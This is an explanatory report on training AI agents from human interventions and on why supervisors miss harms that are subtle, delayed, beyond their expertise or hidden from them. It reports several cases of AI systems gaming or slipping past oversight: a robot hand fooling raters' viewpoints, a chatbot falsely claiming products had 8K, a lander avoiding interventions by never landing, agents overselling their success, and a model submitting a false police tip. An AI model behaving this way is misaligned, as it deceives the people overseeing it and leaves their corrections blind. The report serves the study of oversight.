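# Learning safety from human interventions when supervisors cannot recognize the danger

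## How agents are trained from human takeovers

Learning from interventions trains AI agents using a record of when a person supervising the agent stepped in and when they didn't. The person steps in when the agent's behavior looks wrong, and the agent learns from the record what to avoid. The supervisor may be a safety driver in a self-driving test car, or an operator who watches a robot arm and can take over the controls. Test cars and new robots need supervision anyway, so much of the data comes from routine work. Engineers also don't have to list everything that counts as bad behavior in advance. However, the record can contain only the harms that the person recognized in time.

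In this report, the *supervisor* is the person watching the agent. An *intervention* is any act by the supervisor that blocks, stops or replaces what the agent is doing. A *takeover* is an intervention in which the supervisor also acts in the agent's place for a while. A *silence* is a step at which the supervisor does nothing. Interventions and silences make up the *intervention signal*, the data the agent learns from.

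### States, actions, policies and rewards

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trying actions and receiving scores for them. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of robot learning, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain it with the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp.

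The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as where the object lies, where the gripper is, and how fast it is moving. The robot's cameras and other sensors usually capture only part of the state. An *action* is what the agent does at one step, such as a small motor command, and it leads to a new state. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, and in current systems it is usually a neural network.

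A *reward* is a number that scores what happened at a step, for example 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less in this sum, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. An action's value includes the rewards that follow it, so a penalty at the end of a sequence also lowers the value of the earlier actions that led there.

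Behavior cloning trains a policy without rewards, by teaching it to reproduce the actions a person took in recorded demonstrations. However, the policy can drift into situations that no demonstration covers. If the gripper slides slightly off the object, for example, the policy may not have learned a good action for that position, and small errors compound. Interventions help because they come from situations the agent itself gets into. Many of the methods below therefore start from a *prior policy*, often a cloned one, and use interventions to improve it.

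### Blocking actions and training a blocker

Trial and error has an obvious safety problem: without prior knowledge, the agent has to try a harmful action, or one much like it, before it can learn to avoid it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, proposed to put a human between the agent and its environment. Their scheme, HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning), repeats the same procedure at every step:

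1. The supervisor sees the current state s and the action a that the agent proposes.
2. If the action is acceptable, the supervisor lets it pass and the agent receives its normal reward.
3. If the action is catastrophic, the supervisor sends a safe action a* to the environment instead and replaces the reward with a penalty r*.
4. In both cases the system stores the pair (s, a) with a yes-or-no label for whether the supervisor blocked it.

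No human can supervise an agent for the 100 million steps it may need to learn a video game. So after a few hours the researchers pause the game and train a *Blocker*, a classifier that imitates the supervisor's decisions to block. Once the Blocker does well on labels held back from its training, it permanently replaces the human. It scores each action the agent proposes and blocks those that score above a threshold. Letting a catastrophe through is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold can start very low and rise only until the agent can learn the task.

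The cleanest test was Pong, a simple table-tennis game in which the agent moves a paddle up and down. Saunders and colleagues stipulated that moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen was a catastrophe. In the ordinary game this does no harm at all; they wanted a toy example that was easy to learn. Two of the researchers served as supervisors, with the game slowed down for them. The human time cost C follows from three quantities:

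C = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to a little over four hours. The 120 labeled catastrophes were enough to train the Blocker. The agent mastered Pong without causing a single catastrophe, whereas an agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand. The same Blocker also stopped every catastrophic action that other agents attempted, including an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

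The Blocker stayed on because an agent trained without it could forget to avoid catastrophes. A comparison agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe but was not blocked, and it never stopped causing them. Even in an agent that had mastered the game, the probability of choosing the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Most later methods have no permanent Blocker and rely on the policy to retain what it learned from the interventions.

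Pong was a favorable case. The agent could avert a catastrophe by changing course just before it happened, so the supervisor needed no skill at the game, only the ability to see that a catastrophe was imminent. The environment was slow enough for a human to react. The untrained agent also entered the zone often. After it learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe, and at that rate collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The scheme also blocked every catastrophe in Space Invaders, but in Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the Blocker missed some.

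HIRL labels every action that the supervisor doesn't block as safe in the Blocker's training data. In Pong, these examples outnumbered the catastrophes by 165 to 1. The labels are correct if the supervisor blocks every catastrophic action, but the Blocker is trained to allow any that the supervisor misses.

A similar design now appears in software agents. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 web tasks, and trained language models to predict, for each action the agent proposed, whether the user would step in. The model outputs a choice between asking the user and continuing. The aim was to make the assistant more useful, so the labels cover far more than danger. People stepped in to fix errors, to get past awkward web pages, and to add preferences they had not mentioned, such as a brand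 of toothpaste. People also differed a good deal in how they supervised. One group hardly ever intervened, and Guo and colleagues left it out of the training and test data, presumably because a model trained on those users would mostly learn to continue.

### Copying the correction

A Blocker filters the actions of an agent whose policy is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The other main approach changes the policy directly, and its methods differ in which parts of the record they use. Suppose a test car drives itself for 40 steps, drifting toward the edge of the road near the end, and the safety driver takes the wheel for steps 41 to 50.

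The simplest use of this record is to copy the driver. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, built on DAgger, an earlier algorithm in which an expert supplies the right action for states that the learner visits. In DAgger the expert often does so without being fully in control of the vehicle, and people steer badly when the car does not respond to them. HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated") lets the expert decide when to take control and keep it without interruption until the car is safe again. The action at each step is

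π(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

where π_H is the human, π_N is the learner, x is the full state and o is the part of it that the learner observes. The gate g equals 1 when the expert judges the state to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. Only steps with g = 1 enter the new training data. From the example drive, the learner receives steps 41 to 50 as actions to imitate, and steps 1 to 40 drop out.

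HG-DAgger infers nothing when the expert does not take over, so it does not treat an overlooked danger as approved behavior, but the learner gets no warning about the danger either. The method still relies on an expert who notices trouble and then drives well. It also uses the timing of takeovers to estimate risk. The system logs how uncertain the policy was whenever the expert stepped in, and averages the last quarter of those values to set a threshold for risky situations. In a trial with a real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. Plain DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behavior cloning had one collision and six road departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that the on-road data are too limited to support strong statistical conclusions.

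### Learning from the silence as well

Throwing away the silent steps has a cost. A learner that sees only rescues learns how to recover, and may learn little about staying out of trouble. In 2020 Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed to use the whole record. Their learner estimates a cost Q(s, a) for each action in each state and picks the cheapest. The record supplies three kinds of constraint on those costs, with B a fixed threshold:

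- For silent steps well before a takeover, Q(s, a) ≤ B: the behavior was good enough.
- For the last steps before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B: the behavior was bad.
- For the expert's own steps, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′: the learner should do what the expert did.

The designer chooses how far back the bad stretch reaches. In experiments with a one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues set it at 15 steps, or about three meters. With that setting, steps 1 to 25 of the example drive count as good enough, steps 26 to 40 as bad, and steps 41 to 50 as actions to copy.

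In the small-car experiment, steering was smoother when the method also learned from steps where the human did not intervene. On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving with fewer samples, 560 against 1,120, but it weaved. Its score for jerky steering was 0.0217, against 0.0135 for the method that also used the steps without intervention and 0.0114 for a human driver. HG-DAgger had trained mostly on people swerving away from walls, while the smooth driving was in the steps it did not use.

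This gain depends on a strong assumption, which Spencer and colleagues state explicitly, that the human takes over as soon as the car leaves the region the human considers good enough. They also note that the method works when the expert is consistent. Under those conditions, the absence of a takeover means that the human approves of the driving, which gives the agent a lot of data to learn from.

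### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Another weakness of copying is that rescues are often clumsy. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has done the right thing, but the car should learn to avoid the situation rather than to slam on its brakes. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example in *RLIF* to argue that the moment of the takeover can teach more than the correction does. In RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), the only reward signal is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. In the example drive, step 40 earns the −1, and reinforcement learning carries the penalty back to the drift that preceded it.

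With a human supplying the interventions, this was enough for a real robot arm to learn to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters. The arm reached a 100 percent success rate after six rounds of interaction, about 20 minutes in all.

RLIF asks less of the supervisor's hands than HG-DAgger does, and more of the supervisor's judgment. The corrections may be poor, but the choice of when to intervene has to track how bad the agent's behavior is. Luo and colleagues model this with a value function Q_ref, which stands for the supervisor's own sense of how well things will go after a given action. The supervisor very probably intervenes if

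Q_ref(s, supervisor's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

and very probably stays silent otherwise, where δ is how much worse the agent's action must look before the supervisor acts. Nothing in the formula requires Q_ref to be right, and in simulation the policies got worse as it became less accurate.

Zero is also the highest possible reward, so any episode without interventions gets a perfect score. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) use a simulated lunar lander to show how this can go wrong. The supervisor stepped in only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. The agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Pronovost and colleagues argue that methods based on avoiding interventions, in which they include HIRL and the method of Spencer's group, depend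 on an unstated assumption that the intervention signal is informative enough to determine the desired behavior.

Real supervisors may not follow the assumed timing either. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm through 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's individual actions was nearly the same whether or not people took over, but before takeovers, progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. If this holds more widely, penalizing the last action before a takeover may often penalize the wrong step, and the absence of a takeover may mean little more than that the robot still seemed to be making progress. The study was a small pilot on manipulation tasks, so people watching for danger may behave differently.

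Some recent robot systems do not count a lack of intervention as evidence about the robot's actions. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry and makes espresso. Its training method marks every human correction as a good action and judges the steps the robot took alone with a learned value function, which estimates from the outcomes of past attempts how close the robot is to finishing the task. In the team's experience, corrections fix large mistakes but cannot be counted on to improve subtle aspects of behavior such as overall speed. Judging the robot's own steps by outcomes requires that someone can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

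### The supervisor's judgment as the standard of safety

Saunders and colleagues define catastrophic actions as "actions that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances". They chose this wording to avoid formalizing what a catastrophe is. The supervisor can tolerate slow driving and forbid hitting pedestrians, without anyone writing a rule for either. The later methods also rely on the supervisor's judgment. Kelly and colleagues define the permitted states as those that are safe "as judged by the human expert", and they warn in a footnote against using HG-DAgger where the expert cannot quickly identify unsafe situations and react to them.

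Under this kind of definition, an action counts as a catastrophe in the data only if it looks unacceptable to the supervisor before it takes effect. In Pong this made no practical difference, because whether a catastrophe had occurred depended on the paddle's position on the screen, which anyone watching could see. When the supervisor misses a less visible harm, they let the action pass and the system stores it as safe. Testing the Blocker on held-back labels does not expose the mistake, because those labels come from the same supervisor. The test therefore counts a Blocker as correct when it lets the same harm through.

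## Harm, recognized harm and three ways danger escapes a supervisor

An entry in an intervention record shows whether the supervisor stepped in, but it does not by itself show whether the action was harmful or whether the supervisor recognized the harm in time. In Pong the three answers nearly always agreed, so the Blocker could learn about harm by copying interventions, but in harder tasks the answers differ.

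To tell whether a supervisor missed a harm, we need a definition of harm that does not depend on the supervisor's reaction. Below, we call an action *harmful* if it causes something the designers want the agent to avoid, whether or not anybody notices.

### From harm to intervention

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, divides responding to a harm into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. A supervisor who has detected and understood a harm has recognized it, but may still not stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists some reasons: the supervisor may lack the authority or skill to intervene, may be unwilling, or may have no intervention available that addresses the risk.

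Effort matters too. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a person watching a household robot, who takes over with probability

Φ(V_person − V_robot − c)

where V_person is the value of what the person would do, V_robot is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. A person is more likely to take over from a robot speeding toward a glass jar than toward a plastic one, because more is at stake. If taking over is hard work, they let smaller problems pass. Korkmaz and Bıyık nevertheless take a decision not to intervene as a sign that the robot's actions were "already good enough". On their own model it can also mean that taking over was not worth the trouble, or that the person expected the robot to do something else.

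People can also intervene without recognizing any harm. A precautionary shutdown, for example, can follow a warning sign that nobody yet understands.

### The recognition rate

A simple formula connects harm to the number of interventions in the record:

P(intervene) = P(harmful) × q + P(harmless) × f

P(harmful) is the share of the agent's actions that are harmful, and P(harmless) is the rest. The *recognition rate*, q, is the probability that the supervisor notices a given harmful action in time to intervene. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the supervisor intervenes on a harmless action. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a supervisor who notices harm always intervenes, and it includes in q the cases where the supervisor happens to stop a harmful action for an unrelated reason.

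Suppose that 2 percent of one agent's actions are harmful and its supervisor recognizes 90 percent of those, while 6 percent of a second agent's actions are harmful and its supervisor recognizes 30 percent. Both supervisors also mistakenly intervene on 1 percent of harmless actions. Per thousand actions, the first supervisor intervenes about 28 times and the second about 27 times, but the first misses 2 harmful actions and the second misses 42.

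Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which in the notation used here is

P(harmful) = (P(intervene) − f) / (q − f)

In one example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Other researchers had compared the test with a more reliable laboratory method and found that the rapid test detected 94.1 percent of infections and had a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated share of infected women to 2.4 percent. A similar correction for a supervised agent would need an independent record of which actions were harmful, and no such record exists for harms that nobody recognizes.

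The correction also fails when q equals f, because the denominator is then zero. The supervisor stops harmful actions as often as harmless ones, so the intervention rate carries no information about harm. Supervisors who watch for progress could end up in this position. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that intervenes at one rate when the robot's progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold and at another rate otherwise, so it treats a harmful action that advances the task the same as a harmless one. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with this supervisor as with real people.

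A single q also averages over many kinds of harm. A supervisor may catch nearly every collision but almost no billing errors, and what a learner infers from the misses depends on whether they are concentrated in certain kinds of harm.

### Causes of a low recognition rate

A harm is *subtle* when the evidence is visible but does not stand out. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15-centimeter piece of catheter that stayed in a patient for 12 years, although doctors had several chances to spot it in X-rays and CT scans. Radiologists looking for something else can easily miss a guidewire left behind after surgery, though it is obvious to those searching for one. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. Twenty did not report a picture of a gorilla in the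 last scan, though they could presumably recognize one and eye tracking showed that 12 had looked straight at it.

A harm is *delayed* when the evidence of it appears only after it is too late for an intervention to prevent it. The definition depends on when the evidence appears, which can be long before the damage. A badly designed bridge may stand for decades before it collapses, but the harm is not delayed in this sense, because an engineer can find the fault in the drawings.

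Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which the agent can avert by changing course just before they happen, such as entering the forbidden zone in Pong. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable. By the time the ball is about to go past, the agent may be unable to stop it, and its critical error may lie hundreds of frames back. In such cases, a supervisor who waits until the danger is imminent intervenes too late and attaches the warning to the wrong action. Saunders and colleagues note that driving has catastrophes of both kinds and expect their scheme to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

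A catastrophe that becomes unavoidable early is not always delayed in the sense used here. A very good Pong player might recognize the losing position hundreds of frames ahead and step in, so for that player the evidence came in time. For a novice watching the same frames, the harm is *beyond expertise*, meaning that the supervisor sees the evidence but cannot interpret it.

In the extreme case, the supervisor never sees the evidence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reviews the weaknesses of RLHF, the method of training a model to produce what people rate highly. It describes a simulated robot hand whose raters saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of toward the object, and the raters could not have told the difference even with more attention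 or skill. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a mathematical study of feedback from people who see only part of what happens, found that such feedback can fit several different goals even when the designers know exactly what the person sees.

Accident researchers sort errors in a similar way. Mica Endsley's scheme distinguishes failures to perceive information, to comprehend it, and to project what will happen next. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) applied the scheme to reports from German hospitals and found perception errors in 38 percent of cases, comprehension errors in 31.5 percent and projection errors in 12 percent. These categories do not exactly match the causes above, since perception errors include both data that were unavailable and data that staff failed to monitor.

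The two experts who sorted the cases initially agreed on the type of error in only two thirds of them. When several related errors occurred together, they recorded only the most basic one. The reporting system contains only incidents that somebody eventually noticed and chose to report, so these percentages probably leave out the harms that were hardest to notice.

### Lapses and disagreements about values

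Supervisors also miss danger because they are tired, distracted or slow. A miss is a lapse of this kind, rather than a result of the causes above, if the same supervisor would have intervened when well rested, with the situation frozen at the moment of the action and unlimited time to think. The situation has to stay frozen because a supervisor who could watch what happened next would also recognize delayed harm.

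Lapses are often easy to repair. In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker failed after the agent found a new way to die for extra points. When Saunders and colleagues went back over the 20,000 frames of training data, they could recognize the mislabeled ones, and they spent 20 minutes correcting them. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

More time does not always help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* cites a study in which people checking machine-written summaries with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors.

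The test is less clear-cut for subtle harm, because anyone with unlimited time might eventually check everything visible. It works only if the supervisor's task stays the same. The radiologist, for example, must still be looking for nodules and must not have been told about gorillas.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard for judging an AI's output. The feedback should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect. The rested supervisor has time to reflect but does not know the AI's reasons. A supervisor who knew them would recognize subtle, hidden or highly technical harms that the AI had taken into account, but could still miss a delayed harm that the AI had not foreseen.

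A supervisor who disagrees about values would allow a harmful action even after seeing all the evidence, understanding it and watching the outcome. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* reports that in three RLHF projects, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers 63 to 77 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement probably came from lapses or hard questions rather than different values.

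Each reason for a missing intervention calls for a different remedy:

| Why the supervisor did not intervene | What would have changed that | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Rest or more time | Shorter shifts, a slower pace, a second look at the labels |
| Subtle harm | A hint about where to look | Searches for specific dangers, reviewers with a different task |
| Delayed harm | Seeing the outcome | Judging after the outcome, limits on long plans |
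| Harm beyond expertise | An explanation the supervisor can check | Specialists, AI assistance |
| Evidence never seen | Access to the evidence | More sensors, logs or documents |
| Disagreement about values | None of these | A decision about whose standard applies |

Choosing more capable supervisors may do little about subtle harm. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 participant samples, which found little sign that people who score higher on standard cognitive tests notice unexpected objects more often. They suggest adding reviewers with different expectations, who might not find such objects unexpected.

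### Hard cases

Code that passes its tests can still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent and planted defects that the supplied tests did not catch. In one task, code meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

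Participants failed at different points. In 35 of 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those 35, they did not see what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

The refund error is not a delayed harm, even though it may cost money only months later, because the evidence was in the code from the start. For a competent programmer the error is subtle, and a pointer to the line that handles refunds would probably be enough to reveal it. For a beginner it may also be beyond their expertise. One participant, who accepted code after understanding "the expected output but not all of the implementation", would need an explanation as well as the pointer.

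Some flaws remain hard to judge even after someone has pointed them out. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in code repairs by AI agents, two reviewers classified 35 suspected cases as real, partly real or false alarms, and disagreed on seven.

A drug dose that only a specialist would question is the clearest example of harm beyond expertise. Suppose an agent proposes a dose that is normal for most adults but dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. A nurse reads the dose and the kidney results correctly but sees no conflict between them. The remedy is to have a specialist approve the dose before anyone gives the drug. If the patient shows no symptoms until the damage has happened, the harm is delayed as well as beyond the nurse's expertise. The agent could then learn from hindsight not to repeat the mistake, but only after this patient had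 been harmed.

Other medication errors look similar but need different remedies. In one case Schulz and colleagues analyzed, a patient received ketamine at 50 milligrams per milliliter instead of 1, apparently because the stronger solution was the usual one for sedation. Staff recognized the error at the next shift change, which suggests a lapse. In another case, a pump programmed for one drug was delivering another, and the name on its display was in small print. That error was subtle, and larger type would have helped more than a specialist.

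Advice can please a user now and harm them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. In one example, the shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely says that two of the three models on offer have it. The shopper is satisfied with the advice and finds out the truth only after buying.

It is also a case in which the supervisor never sees the evidence. The chatbot had a table of product features, which Liang and colleagues hid from the shopper. Showing the shopper the table would expose the false claim before the purchase. The remedy that Liang and colleagues propose is closer to asking for the rating after the purchase, which makes the training signal more accurate but does not get this shopper's money back. For career advice, there is no such table to show, and much of the evidence will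 exist only years later.

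## How often attentive supervisors miss harm

To measure a recognition rate, researchers need to know which of an agent's actions were harmful, including those the supervisor let through. They usually ensure this by planting the faults themselves, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in their coding study. Most participants made some effort to check the agent's work, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent.

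### Defects that pass the tests

Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. Code with a silent defect broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks that came with the task. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

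The visible failures were easy by design. A comment next to the failed checks pointed out the problem, and participants could not hand off the code until the checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people "readily identified" these faults. With the silent defects, participants had to think of the problem themselves. They recognized 32 of 71 (45 percent), slightly more than they repaired, because they failed to fix four of the defects they recognized.

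This average covers defects that participants fixed at very different rates. Nine of 12 participants fixed the code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged two classes when one began at the exact moment the other ended. The researchers had not seen this difference in their pilot, which suggests that even people who plant faults find it hard to predict which ones others will miss.

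Programming experience helped, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because the beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven. Still, even the advanced group left more than four in ten defects unfixed. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

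Confidence was a poor guide to who had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The less experienced programmers were no less confident than the others. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate success from failure either. The designer of a system that learns from interventions therefore could not use these signals to identify when a supervisor was not really checking and discount their silence.

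Two other measures were better signs of whether a participant had caught the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the gap is presumably time spent fixing the defect. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their own checking, on average, almost a full point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect. A supervisor's sense of having been more careful than usual may therefore help predict whether they caught a defect, even if their confidence does not.

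The 43 failures break down as follows:

| Where checking failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A specific check, but for the wrong risk | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant misread | 5 |
| Defect recognized but not fixed | 4 |

Only six of these cases involved no extra effort. In the largest group, people did check, but in ways that could not expose the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, and wrote a test for that requirement. Telling supervisors to pay more attention would probably not have helped much in the 23 cases with generic checks, because those people needed an idea of what might be wrong.

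Feedback may supply such ideas. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks suited the task better and they read the results more accurately. Practice could explain some of this improvement. Supervisors in ordinary work seldom get such feedback, because someone would first have to discover the harms they missed.

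Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an agent that learns from interventions to avoid obvious mistakes gives its supervisor fewer reminders to look closely, so the recognition rate for the remaining harms could fall as the agent improves.

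### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

A coding participant can stop and run another test, but someone watching a web agent has to keep up with it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of supervision on pages with *dark patterns*, designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The team built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks on their own and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on eight others. They did not know the study was about manipulation.

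In the supervised tasks, participants watched recordings of Operator at work. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. These responses are close to silence and intervention, although participants could not take over from the agent.

Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent of the time when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their own results show improvement in ten. Four designs had a perfect score in both conditions, and two did slightly worse under supervision. Five designs still got past at least 18 percent of supervisors:

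| Design | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Forced disclosure of personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised or made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on roughly a dozen people at most, so the drop for registration could easily be due to chance. The low scores at the bottom of the table are harder to dismiss as chance. People working alone often accepted registration as normal because other sites had required it. They also scanned pages for anything that stood out, so they missed information the designer had made inconspicuous.

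In an earlier phase of the study, without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five, which are the five in the table. It therefore left the decision to a person in the cases where people were least reliable. The study did not pair supervisors with a less careful agent, so some of the improvement over people working alone may come from Operator's own choices.

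When asked after each task, participants also reported noticing no dark patterns more often when supervising (66 percent of the time) than when working alone (59 percent). Several had looked only at the product the agent picked. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." The display showed the agent's plan beside its live actions, and eight people described switching between the two. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the page.

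People avoided more manipulation while noticing less of it because many stopped the agent at the first thing they did not expect, such as when it accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Otherwise they tended to accept its choices. These stops protected them in the experiment, but they would be an ambiguous training signal. An agent might learn to scroll through the terms and then accept them anyway.

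### What prompts people to step in

In the robot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people took over after progress had stalled rather than after single bad actions. The eight participants supervised about 2,000 attempts at three simulated manipulation tasks, a total of some 200,000 steps, of which about 40,000 were under human control. For each task the team also trained a reference policy that performed it very well, and used the values it had learned as a yardstick. The result rests on two measures:

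- The quality of a single action is Q\*(s, a) / Q\*(s, a\*), where a is the robot's action, a\* is the reference policy's action, and Q\* is the expected success after each.
- Recent progress is V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}), where V\* is the value of a state and k is the number of steps to look back. It was lower before takeovers for every participant.

In data the team had set aside, a rule based on progress also predicted takeovers better than a rule based on the quality of the current action, catching 61 percent of them compared with 45 percent. Only 17.5 percent of the moments the progress rule flagged were real takeovers, which is about twice the rate expected from random guessing but leaves most of the timing unexplained.

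According to the paper's appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the researchers instructed them to do this, the instruction may partly explain why takeovers followed stalled progress.

An intervention signal may track visible failure at the task more than it tracks danger. This inference goes beyond the paper by Teegavarapu and colleagues, who wanted to make robots learn faster and whose tasks involved no danger. It is plausible, though, because harmful behavior often doesn't look like failure. A web agent that accepts a harmful default finishes its task sooner than one that stops to change it, and a coding agent whose tests pass appears to be finished even if its code is harmful. A supervisor who waits for the agent to get stuck would have no reason to step in in either case.

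Everyday use of coding agents offers some indirect support. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. Far more often, after about 46 percent of prompts, they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

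These rates hardly changed with the agent's share of the code. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, sessions in which people and the agent shared the work, and sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the code, known as *vibe coding*. Interruptions ranged from 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns across the three groups. The rate of new security flaws varied much more, with an automated scanner finding 0.12 per thousand lines in the human-written group, 0.15 in the shared group and 0.47 in the vibe-coded group.

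So the code with the most flaws did not get correspondingly more objections. Part of the reason may be that vibe coders, who hand over all the coding, read less of it. They kept 65 percent of what the agent wrote, compared with 56 percent in shared work, but Baumann and colleagues point out that this could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. The comparison between objections and flaws is rough because interruptions are counted per turn and flaws per line, the groups may have worked on different kinds of software, and the scanner finds only the types of flaw it has rules for. The developers were also early adopters of a logging tool and may not be typical.

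People also cannot rely on the agent to report its own failures. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organization, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8 percent of the logged sessions. A user who judged progress by the agent's summary would see nothing wrong in those sessions.

### A false tip to the police

A mistake can go unnoticed for months even if it would be obvious to anyone who read it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was working through a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found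 it in the website's records, where it had been labeled as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anyone watching the model fill in the form would have seen, without any expertise, that it had no information about a murder, but apparently nobody was watching. If the test had been feeding an intervention record, the record would have listed the false tip as another action with no intervention.

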